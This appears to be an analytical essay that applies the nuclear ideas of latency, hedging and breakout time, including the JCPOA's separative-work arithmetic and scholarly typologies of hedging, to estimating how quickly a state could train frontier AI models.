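# Nuclear Latency and Hedging as a Model for Latent Frontier AI Capacity

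## Latency, hedging and the nuclear threshold, and how the ideas reached AI

A state has nuclear latency when it has the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons but has not built them. It already has much of what a bomb would require (the plants, the material, the physicists and engineers), usually because it runs a civilian nuclear industry. Some latent states have no interest in going further. Others deliberately keep the option open, a policy that political scientists call hedging. States usually hold back. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts some thirty states that explored nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, and nine states have them today.

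In the 2020s, people working on artificial intelligence began to borrow these ideas. A country with large stocks of AI chips, big data centres and experienced researchers might be able to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) soon after deciding to, even if it had promised other states that it would not. Its position would resemble that of a country with enrichment plants but no bomb. How closely the two cases match depends on physical facts about uranium and plutonium, which shaped the nuclear vocabulary.

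### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

A nuclear explosion needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going. Bombs use two such fissile materials, plutonium and uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction.

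Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave alike chemically and differ in weight by only about 1 per cent, so most plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges at 50,000 to 100,000 revolutions a minute, which drives the heavier atoms outward. One centrifuge achieves very little, so operators link hundreds or thousands, with each stage passing slightly richer gas to the next. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapon designers want around 90. The same centrifuges can produce both, and going from reactor fuel to weapons grade takes less separative work than the percentages suggest.

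In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel among intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant dissolves this fuel and chemically extracts the plutonium behind about two metres of shielding, processing tons of fuel to get kilograms of plutonium. Several governments wanted such plants for civilian energy, because early planners thought uranium was scarce and hoped to use the recovered plutonium in breeder reactors, which would make more fuel than they burned. Breeders never became commercially important, but the plutonium still exists, and once it is out of the spent fuel, a technician can work with it in a glove box.

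A country can therefore acquire both kinds of plant for electricity and end up with most of what is hard to make for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, puts the amount needed for a first weapon at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Levite and Dalton list five requirements for a usable arsenal: fissile material, a working warhead design, a delivery vehicle, armed forces trained to handle the weapons, and a political strategy for holding or using the option. Analysts mostly measure fissile material because it is hard to make, comparatively easy to observe, and countable in kilograms. Levite and Dalton find this understandable but warn that it can produce very misleading assessments.

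Estimates of nuclear capability are misleading when they ignore fissile material. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, reviewed the datasets that political scientists had used to count "nuclear-capable" states. Stephen Meyer used industrial indicators such as steel and nitric acid output, with car and radio manufacture as proxies for explosives and electronics experts, and counted 34 capable states in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the list, assumed that any state could buy uranium, and counted 48 for 1992. His list omitted North Korea, which had been removing plutonium-bearing fuel from its Yongbyon reactor since 1989. In a later dataset by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, Trinidad and Tobago scored higher than North Korea for 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Sagan recommended assessing reactors, enrichment and reprocessing before industrial indicators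 such as steel.

The same mistake got into public debate. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 countries or more knew how to make a bomb *if* they had the fissile material. Greenpeace turned this into a claim that 35 to 40 countries could build one within several months.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves open

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers. All other members promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. The treaty does not define "manufacture", ban enrichment or reprocessing, or limit stocks of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A member may withdraw on ninety days' notice if its security requires it.

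Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators knowingly left this gap because many governments would renounce the bomb only if they kept the option of building one in an emergency. The bargain rested on some optimistic assumptions, including that few non-nuclear states would stockpile near-weapons-grade material under a peaceful pretext.

Safeguards have a similar gap. Inspectors check whether a state's declaration of its nuclear material is correct and complete, but they have no routine mandate to look for warhead design or missile work. The IAEA can therefore confirm that a state's stockpile is in order even as that stockpile brings the state closer to a weapon. Iran went furthest in this direction. Until Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, it was the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a level with no clear civilian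 purpose, and its officials maintained that all of this was lawful. Levite and Dalton judge that a state able to assemble a weapon within hours or days has presumably gone beyond what is allowed, but no treaty defines the exact limit.

### Sorting the terms

Writers often use latency, hedging and threshold interchangeably. Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, accepts that latency is real but calls it "slippery" in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024). Levite and Dalton try to define the terms by both how long a state would need to build a weapon and whether it wants the option. All the times in their scale are rough estimates.

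| Status | Time to a weapon | What the state has |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | More than 2 years | General technical capacity, with no weapons aim |
| Hedging | More than 6 months | Capabilities it has built deliberately as a reversible option |
| Threshold | About 3 to 6 months | A programme for fissile material, basic weapon design and delivery, and a plan to finish quickly |
| Device nearly ready | Weeks | Separate components for a first crude device |
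| Weapons almost ready for delivery | Hours to days | Cores and explosive packages, kept apart |
| Deliverable weapons | None | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft |

A threshold state is one that could make at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. The phrase "a screwdriver's turn away" describes a shorter time, further down the table, although Levite and Dalton use it to mean weeks in one place and hours or days in another. They are referring to India and Pakistan in the 1990s, which kept the parts of their weapons separate and relied on everyone knowing it.

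The scale ties each length of time to a motive, which is a weakness when applying it to a real country. A state may be four months from a bomb it does not want, only because it has a large civilian programme. Levite and Dalton acknowledge this when they discuss intent, but their table has no obvious row for such a state.

Other scholars use latency more broadly. Sagan defines it as how quickly a state could develop a weapon from its present level of technology if it chose to. He distinguishes this from self-sufficiency, the ability to eventually develop one entirely without foreign help, which he says no nuclear power has ever shown. Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Influence without Arms*, whose first chapter is *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, is about the influence that such a capacity may give a state. He treats enrichment and reprocessing plants as the mark of latency, whatever the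 government intends. The broad sense is more useful because outsiders can often estimate a state's capacity long before they can determine what its government wants. In this sense, latency is the capacity itself, and hedging is a policy of keeping it in reserve.

Breakout time is the time between deciding to cross an agreed or feared line and gaining the capability beyond it, which for a nuclear programme usually means enough fissile material for one bomb. The name comes from openly breaking out of a commitment, at sites inspectors know about. A state that works at secret sites instead is attempting a sneak-out, which would presumably take longer and give other governments less warning.

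### From Wohlstetter to Narang

The worry predates most of these terms. In 1976 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that civilian nuclear programmes would bring many countries close to a bomb without their breaking any rules. The next year he and his colleagues published *Swords from Plowshares*, which Sagan treats as the pioneering study of the subject. They grouped the states without nuclear weapons by how much work remained to build one. Nine already had full access to fissile material and could have a weapon within one year: Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Fifteen had a reactor but no plutonium outside spent fuel, and would need four years, mainly to build a reprocessing plant. All the others would need at least six years.

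Of the nine states in the list's one-year group, only South Africa has built nuclear weapons in the almost fifty years since. Pakistan and Israel came from the four-year group, and North Korea came from the remainder. Israel's placement was doubtful even then, because US intelligence had considered it able to assemble weapons at very short notice as early as 1968. Technical nearness was a poor predictor of which states would build weapons. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the study helped bring about tighter American controls on nuclear exports, and Sagan calls the study a kind of self-denying prophecy. He also points out that the estimates were based on American experience and assumed that a government that decided to build weapons would meet no serious obstacles at home or abroad.

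In a 2002 article, Ariel Levite described nuclear hedging as a national strategy between pursuing a nuclear weapon and abandoning one. The concept helped explain why the large number of nuclear states people feared in the 1960s had not appeared, and it implied that nonproliferation policy should mainly try to buy time. Levite then spent five years as a senior official of the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. His *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019) argued that intelligence estimates and scholarly studies had read weapons intent into programmes where there was little or none, largely because analysts had not seriously considered other motives.

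In between, Sagan had concluded that any general measure of latency was likely to be "a chimera". Two states with identical plants may take very different times to reach a bomb, depending on how urgently their leaders want it, how well their bureaucracies work and what outsiders do to stop them. Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, avoided this problem in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) by asking how states pursue weapons instead of how fast they could get them. He listed hedging alongside three strategies of active pursuit, which are sprinting for the bomb, hiding the work, and sheltering behind a great power that has reasons to tolerate the program.

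Narang's 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb* divides hedging into three kinds, and *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), a review of the book, sets out the conditions that lead to each. Narang expects a state that faces no acute security threat to choose technical hedging, in which it develops relevant technology and its attitude to weapons is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". A threatened state that a great power has formally promised to defend chooses insurance hedging. It shortens the time it would need to build weapons and lets its protector know that it will build them if the protection fails. A threatened state with no protector becomes a hard hedger if it lacks a domestic consensus for the bomb, and its attitude is "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". If it has that consensus, it goes on to active pursuit. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*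 gives Narang's examples: Argentina and Brazil as technical hedgers, Japan and Germany as insurance hedgers, and Sweden and Switzerland as hard hedgers.

This is more useful to a policymaker than a number of months alone, because each kind of hedger has a different trigger. For an insurance hedger it is the loss of the alliance, and for a hard hedger it is a change in domestic politics. Shaw's serious reservation is that Narang studied only states that had considered the bomb, so the theory does not explain the larger group of states that never did, including some with substantial nuclear industries.

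### Japan in 1977 and now, and a Yugoslav warning

Scholars classify Japan in very different ways. In 1977, Wohlstetter's group put it one year from a weapon. Japan has been able to reprocess plutonium since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop weapons within months, though they see little public evidence of active plans. Narang considers Japan the model insurance hedger. Japanese officials have told Washington that Japan would go nuclear without an unequivocal American guarantee, and Satoshi Morimoto, while defence minister, spoke of a "latent deterrent". According to Shaw, Japanese leaders of all parties hint at the bomb whenever the security environment worsens, and the United States responds by reaffirming its nuclear umbrella.

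Japan is at or near the threshold if the test is how many months it would need to build a weapon, a hedger if the test is what its ministers have said, and merely latent if the test is whether it plans to build one. Analysts largely agree about Japan's plants and plutonium but disagree about which statements count as evidence of a policy. That evidence is still changing. In 2025 the prime minister announced a review of Japan's long-standing non-nuclear principles and met opposition at home.

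In Yugoslavia's case, the outward signs were wrong. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* opens with an announcement on 11 March 1977 by General Ivan Kukoč, a senior commander, that the country had built up an industrial and research capacity that could basically meet the needs of its armed forces. *Tito's Nuclear Legacy* (Potter, Miljanic and Slaus, 2000) reports a blunter statement that month by a senior military official, very likely Kukoč, who said that Yugoslavia had no atomic bomb but might have to reconsider its abstinence unless the nuclear powers changed their behaviour. Yugoslavia did have some capacity, since the Vinča institute near Belgrade had a laboratory-scale reprocessing facility by 1966.

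By 1977 the Yugoslav leadership had already decided to build a weapon, though to a foreign government its position must have looked like a clear case of hedging by a state that had been in the NPT since 1970. Ivo Slaus, one of the three writers, attended a secret meeting in June 1974, less than a month after India's first nuclear test, where military officers told the heads of the research institutes to use an expanded power programme as cover for a parallel military one. The Wilson Center's *Yugoslavia's Ambiguous Nuclear Policy in the 1960s and 1970s* describes what followed as a covert breach of the treaty by a government that continued to promote it in public.

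In Narang's terms, Yugoslavia was a hider that outsiders mistook for a hedger. It also pursued the bomb without much urgency. Potter and colleagues infer that the programme received few resources before 1982, and the presidency ended it in 1987 without a bomb. Levite's complaint about alarmist analysts is fair, since outsiders have suspected weapons programmes that did not exist, but they have also missed at least one real programme, Yugoslavia's.

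### From uranium to chips

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly, first to make the model better at predicting text, then as it practises tasks and receives feedback. Each adjustment takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which specialised chips perform in parallel. Analysts measure this computing work, or compute, in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP), and often express a stock of chips as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

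An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, but in practice delivers perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a hundred thousand of them running for a hundred days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations and draw roughly 150 megawatts. A developer also needs data, a team that knows how to keep such a run from failing, and many smaller experiments beforehand.

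AI looks easier to control than uranium in one respect, because the supply of chips is narrower. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the densest circuits. It makes about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on a single German firm, Carl Zeiss, for the optics. Centrifuge parts generally have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier.

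Weights fit the comparison with uranium less well. When training ends they are a file, and anyone who has the file can run and modify the model. Companies with the strongest models keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish theirs, and the best published models trail the private ones by some months. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, which brings them near the leader at much lower cost. Uranium has no equivalent of published weights or distillation.

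In a 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues compared the nuclear and AI supply chains. They noted that both technologies depend on a special input that few can make and governments can track, enriched uranium for one and advanced chips for the other. The comparison holds up to a point, but a chip is in some ways more like a centrifuge. It does the computing, is not used up by training, and serves ordinary customers the rest of the time. A country's latent frontier AI capacity therefore includes more than its chips. It consists of the chips, power, people, know-how and existing models that would let the country build frontier AI, or pass an agreed limit on it, if it chose to. An AI hedger would be a state that deliberately keeps this capacity as an option while holding back from using it.

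The idea of breakout time reached AI through arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice a dash for one and respond. In 2026 a proposal that circulated before a planned September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping applied the same design to a pause on frontier AI, and draft AI agreements use the concept too. The proposal would set the limit at a point from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach the dangerous level. The proposal's reason for requiring a longer margin than the Iran deal is that each better AI model helps to build the next, whereas the last kilogram of enriched uranium takes as much work as the first.

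## Calculating a nuclear breakout time

The one-year breakout time in the Iran deal came from a simple calculation. An analyst estimates the enrichment work a state still needs to do to produce enough uranium for one bomb, then divides it by the work its centrifuges can do in a year. The physics is settled, but the answer also depends on a few assumptions, and analysts who make different reasonable choices can get results that differ by months.

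### One bomb's worth

Most analysts base the calculation on the significant quantity, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, which is enriched to 20 per cent or above, this is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. A state that enriches to 90 per cent therefore needs 27.8 kilograms of uranium.

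The figure allows for losses in conversion and machining. It is neither a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction, nor the minimum for a weapon, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The IAEA has a practical reason to keep its figure, because it bases inspection schedules on it. Halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, on a budget that Moore describes as chronically short. Breakout time is proportional to this quantity, so the enrichment times below would halve for a weapon designer who needed only half the uranium.

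### Measuring the work

Percentage points are a poor measure of what a centrifuge does because the gain depends on the gas fed in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* notes that a machine full of one pure isotope would spin as usual and enrich nothing. In 1941 the physicist Paul Dirac found a measure that does not depend on the feed. He assigned each batch of gas a value, equal to its mass times a function V(x) of its uranium-235 share x, and chose V so that a given machine always adds the same amount of value.

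That requirement is enough to fix the function. A centrifuge multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a small constant factor, which means that it shifts x by an amount δ proportional to x(1 − x). The shift is largest for an even mixture and vanishes for a pure gas. If the machine splits a mass M into two halves, one at x + δ and one at x − δ, the total value rises by ½M·V″(x)·δ². This gain is the same at every x only if V″(x) = 1/[x(1 − x)]². Setting V and its slope to zero at x = ½ gives

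V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Separative work is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in. With F kilograms of feed, P of product and T of tails (the depleted leftovers),

work = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

The masses must balance, so F = P + T, and applying the same balance to uranium-235 gives F/P = (x_P − x_T)/(x_F − x_T). Because V is a pure number, separative work is measured in kilograms, which the industry calls separative work units.

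### From natural uranium, and from 60 per cent

Suppose a state enriches natural uranium from 0.711 to 90 per cent uranium-235 and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. It needs 0.897/0.00411, or about 218, kilograms of feed for each kilogram of product. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so each kilogram of product takes 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193, separative work units. Producing 27.8 kilograms therefore takes about 5,360 units and six tonnes of natural uranium.

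A state that already has uranium at 60 per cent and accepts tails at 20 per cent needs only 1.75 kilograms of feed per kilogram of product. The work is 1.758 + 0.75 × 0.832 − 1.75 × 0.081, or 2.24 units per kilogram. A significant quantity takes about 60 units and 49 kilograms of feed. Making that feed from natural uranium would have taken some 6,100 units, so about 99 per cent of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 60 per cent. Most of the work comes early because the plant has to process tonnes of uranium-238 to collect a few kilograms of uranium-235.

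The same formula gives the steps in between. The last column shows the running time on 5,060 IR-1s, Iran's first-generation centrifuges, at about 0.9 units a year each. It leaves out the time needed to rearrange the machines.

| Starting material | Tails | Uranium needed | Separative work | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 | 14 months |
| Reactor grade, 3.67% | 1% | 926 kg | 1,290 | 3.4 months |
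| 20% | 5% | 157 kg | 260 | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 | 5 days |

This is why 60 per cent enrichment alarmed other governments so much. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to that level when the bombing began in June 2025. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that this was enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure, which divides the uranium-235 in the stock by 25 kilograms. But a plant that enriched the stock further and left tails at 20 per cent would get enough for only nine.

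An operator with plenty of natural uranium can enrich faster by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. In the natural-uranium case, raising the tails from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent cuts the separative work from 5,360 units to about 4,730 and shortens the breakout time from 14 months to twelve and a half, but it requires a third more feed.

### Which limits gave the deal its year

In the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the framework that negotiators reached in April 2015, officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the deal would stretch it to at least a year, for at least ten years. USIP's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015), which reproduces the agreement of that July, contains the limits that were supposed to achieve this:

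- Iran would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1s, all at its Natanz plant, for ten years.
- For fifteen years it would not enrich above 3.67 per cent, and its stock would stay at or below 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin.
- For fifteen years it would keep all nuclear material out of Fordow, its other enrichment plant, where 1,044 IR-1s would remain.

The 5,060 machines can do about 4,550 units a year. Starting from natural uranium, they would need to do 5,360, which would take the 14 months shown in the table. But Iran would also have its permitted stock of 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to 3.67 per cent. About two-thirds of that weight is uranium, so the stock contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, and enriching it has already taken about 940 units. Subtracting these leaves 4,420 units, or 11.6 months. The April summary described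 the cap simply as 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Reading that as the weight of the uranium itself gives about 10.4 months.

Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, many times the 926 kilograms needed for a bomb. Cutting the centrifuges to 5,060 but leaving that stock in place would have given a breakout time of 3.4 months. Cutting only the stock, with all 19,000 centrifuges available and counted as IR-1s, would have given about 3.1 months. Neither cut alone would have brought the breakout time close to a year. The ceiling on enrichment mattered just as much, because 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 20 per cent would have been enough for a weapon after about three weeks of further enrichment.

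These calculations also explain some of the agreement's rules on pipework and surplus centrifuges. Adding Fordow's 1,044 centrifuges would have cut the breakout time from 11.6 months to less than ten. The agreement therefore required Iran to remove the pipework that linked Fordow's idle groups of centrifuges to one another. At Natanz, Iran had to dismantle the surplus centrifuges and their gas pipes and store them under IAEA monitoring, for use only as spares.

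American officials described the negotiation in similar terms. Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)* (2015) quotes one calling breakout time the "fundamental redline" and explaining that a concession in one place had to be offset elsewhere. A State Department briefing that month, reprinted by ENEWSPF (2015), likewise treated the stockpile and the number and type of centrifuges as parts of one equation. The six powers negotiating with Iran each had their own model and did not share the workings, but the official said their results were "remarkably similar". This agreement is better evidence for the arithmetic than for the assumptions, which all six may have shared. The official would not give Israel's estimate, but a reporter at the briefing recalled Prime Minister Netanyahu saying that it was shorter.

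### Why a year

The one-year target seems to have begun as a compromise. *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces its first prominent appearance to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as President Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore said the administration would "settle for" a year's notice, which would give it more than enough time to destroy the facility. By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was calling a year the minimum, and in February 2015 the British foreign secretary called it the six powers' key red line.

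Within that year other governments were supposed to detect a violation, impose new sanctions and, if those failed, attack before Iran had enough material. Chin and Lincy argued that sanctions take longer than a year to work, so a one-year target relies on the threat of force whether or not its supporters admit it. They quoted the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who thought it "illusory" to expect new sanctions to change the minds of leaders who had already chosen to break an agreement openly. Kerry, unlike Samore, had not mentioned a military response.

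Others thought a year was too short even to act on a warning. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, a 2015 newspaper article preserved on the website of the think tank Derasat, Michael Hayden, Olli Heinonen and Ray Takeyh pointed out that American officials would first have to validate any sign of cheating through a bureaucratic process. The time other states have to act is the breakout time minus the time they take to notice, agree on what they have seen and decide what to do. None of the officials whom Chin and Lincy quote showed how the year was divided among these tasks, and Chin and Lincy concluded that the rationale for the one-year figure was unclear.

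### From gas to a weapon

At the end of the calculated period, the state has a container of enriched gas. It still has to convert the gas to metal, shape the core, combine it with explosives and electronics, and fit the resulting device to a missile or aircraft. Estimates of how long this takes differ enormously, mainly because they assume different starting points.

The IAEA estimates that it takes one to three weeks to turn a pure uranium compound into finished metal components. It assumes that the state has already built the facilities, tested the processes, and made and tested every non-nuclear part. The estimate excludes the time needed to move the material and assemble the device. The IAEA uses it to plan how quickly inspectors must detect a diversion, so a pessimistic estimate is appropriate. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that the work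 after enrichment takes several months or longer. Sagan describes a 2006 study in which Robert Harney and colleagues divided the making of a first uranium weapon into 196 tasks. They estimated that the project would take 216 weeks, including enrichment, for a state that left the NPT with a prototype enrichment plant already running.

Sagan thinks Harney's estimate could be too short because it assumes that new proliferators are as competent as the United States, or much too long because it assumes that they would test as carefully. A government willing to use a crude gun-type design, in which one piece of uranium is fired into another, could skip many of the tasks in the estimate. It could also do much of the remaining work in secret before it finished enriching its uranium.

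A breakout time is hard to interpret on its own. Levite and Dalton note that a state behind on fissile material but ahead on warhead and missile work may reach a deliverable weapon sooner than a state in the opposite position. Two countries with the same breakout time may therefore be years apart in reaching a deliverable weapon.

The convention of calculating breakout for a single bomb is also questionable. The Arms Control Association argues that Iran would be very unlikely to leave the NPT for one untested weapon, which would have to work perfectly and get past the region's missile defences. A test would very probably reveal the effort. Building several weapons would require more enriched uranium, giving others more time to react. This argument is good for a state starting from natural uranium, but it is poor for one with a large stock at 60 per cent, which could enrich enough for five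 weapons in less than a month on the deal's 5,060 centrifuges.

Estimates for Japan show how much breakout time depends on the goal. Sagan reports that outsiders often estimated six months to a year, while an internal government study after North Korea's 2006 test reportedly estimated three to five years. The Japanese study covered a miniaturised warhead on a missile, along with a breeder reactor and a larger reprocessing plant to supply it.

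### Secret plants

The one-year figure covered only declared sites. American intelligence agencies judged that if Iran decided to build a weapon, it would more likely attempt a "sneak-out" using secret sites. Crisis Group noted that virtually every state seeking the bomb over the previous three decades had taken that route, with varying success, including North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania. Iran had built Natanz and Fordow covertly and declared them only after Western intelligence exposed them. Crisis Group argued that a fixation on breakout distracts from transparency and monitoring, the two main safeguards against a sneak-out.

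The deal addressed this separately from the one-year figure. Inspectors would monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its production of rotors and bellows, the critical moving parts of a centrifuge, for 20 years. To run a secret plant, Iran would have had to hide a supply of both uranium and centrifuges.

How hard it is to enrich uranium secretly depends on the declared stock, so breakout and sneak-out are more closely linked than they look. To make one significant quantity in a year, a hidden plant would need six tonnes of undeclared natural uranium and nearly 6,000 IR-1s, enough to fill a large building. If the state could secretly divert 49 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, it would in theory need only about 70 IR-1s, which would fit in a workshop. The caps on stock and enrichment level therefore made secret enrichment harder too, which a breakout time for declared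 sites does not capture.

### Skill and organisation

All of these calculations assume that the people involved can do the work. Sagan, who had faulted political scientists for overlooking fissile material, also criticized the technical literature. Its writers carefully studied how long states need to make the material and build a weapon from it, but they assumed that any state with the material could use it in the time engineers estimate.

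The political scientist Jacques Hymans, as Sagan summarises him, predicts that regimes built on extreme personal rule, where leaders buy loyalty with state resources and nobody can check them, will take longer to master each stage of nuclear technology and will fail more often. In Romania, Elena Ceauşescu, the president's wife, ran the programme and hired scientists largely according to whether they would promote her for a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Libya's programme also failed. Rivalry among leaders can have a similar effect. In Egypt in the 1960s, Nasser kept the weapons programme short of money partly because its head was an ally of his main rival.

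The historical record suggests that failure is common. In a 2005 survey by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which Sagan reproduces, 18 countries had taken an interest in centrifuge enrichment and seven had produced more than gram quantities. Those that reached significant production took 14 years on average. Sagan warns against using such averages as forecasts, since they mix rich and poor countries and export controls have tightened. The figures also describe the years before a state has a working plant. A state that has run centrifuges for a decade has already passed much of Hymans's test for enrichment, though it may never have cast a uranium core.

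Sagan calls the theory promising but offers two cases that don't fit it well. Hymans counts North Korea among the badly governed regimes, yet it produced plutonium under sanctions and tested a device in 2006, with disappointing results, and another in 2009 that experts widely considered a success. Saddam Hussein's Iraq was corrupt, and frightened laboratory officials exaggerated their progress to him, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found Iraq much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated. Adding years to the CIA's estimate to account for incompetence would have made it less accurate.

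## Estimating an AI breakout time

An AI breakout time, like a nuclear one, is the remaining work divided by the rate at which a state can do it. For uranium, the IAEA specifies the amount of material needed, and Dirac's formula gives the work required to enrich it. For AI, the analyst has to choose what capability counts as breakout, which models the state starts from, what chips and people it can use, and how fast they can produce better models. Defensible choices give estimates from a few hours to several years.

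### The finish line

Training compute is the easiest breakout threshold to verify, because inspectors can count chips and hours. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

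A government that cares most about its relative position might put the breakout line at its own best model, so that a rival breaks out by matching it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses this line in a mathematical study of how long two AI powers could sustain a pause. The line moves whenever the leader improves.

The line could also be automated AI research, the point at which models do the work of the people who build them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), argues that developers must avoid this kind of self-improvement without human oversight. Gan has this stretch start with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and end with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This line probably matters most, and it is the hardest to see from outside because a company could cross it without releasing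 anything.

### Counting the compute

If the finish line is a training run of C operations, and a state has N chips that each perform p operations a second and achieve a share e of that in practice, then

time = C / (N × p × e)

An H100's peak performance, p, is about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Estimates of e, the fraction of that peak achieved in practice, run from 30 per cent, which the research group Epoch AI uses in one illustration, to about 40 per cent, so 35 per cent is a reasonable middle value. At that rate, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a day. They would need about 330 days for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and a million H100s would need about 33 days.

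| Size of the run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 days | 8 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 months | 33 days | 3.3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 9 years | 330 days | 33 days |

Changing only the utilisation rate changes the 330-day estimate to 386 days at 30 per cent or 289 days at 40 per cent. The draft treaty's figure of about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP on 16 H100s is right only if the chips run at nearly full speed. At 35 per cent utilisation, the run takes three weeks.

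The count also assumes that the chips are already in a building with power. For a state that must first build one, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and twelve months as the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site. Epoch AI gives similar figures. xAI finished its Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and building a new chip factory takes four to five years. A state that had to build a cluster like Colossus before its 10²⁷ run would need at least fifteen months for both.

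A latent state may skip all of this because its chips already serve paying customers and it only has to reassign them. When Epoch AI examined chip rental, Google's cloud service accepted reservations six hours to three days ahead. The nuclear equivalent is a state whose centrifuges are already installed and enriching uranium for reactor fuel.

### Better algorithms

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability, so a breakout threshold set in FLOP gradually becomes outdated. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the rate. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves fourfold a year, a halving time of six months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold a year, or seven and a half months,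 from the prices of open models. At threefold a year, a model that takes 330 days to train on 100,000 H100s today would take 110 days if training started a year from now, and 37 days if it started in two years.

The agreement among the three is only partly reassuring. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly gain at several times, possibly ten times or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. At tenfold a year, the 330 days would fall to 33 after one year and about three after two. Epoch AI also suspects that better training data explains most of the gain. If so, a follower may be able to buy or copy much of it.

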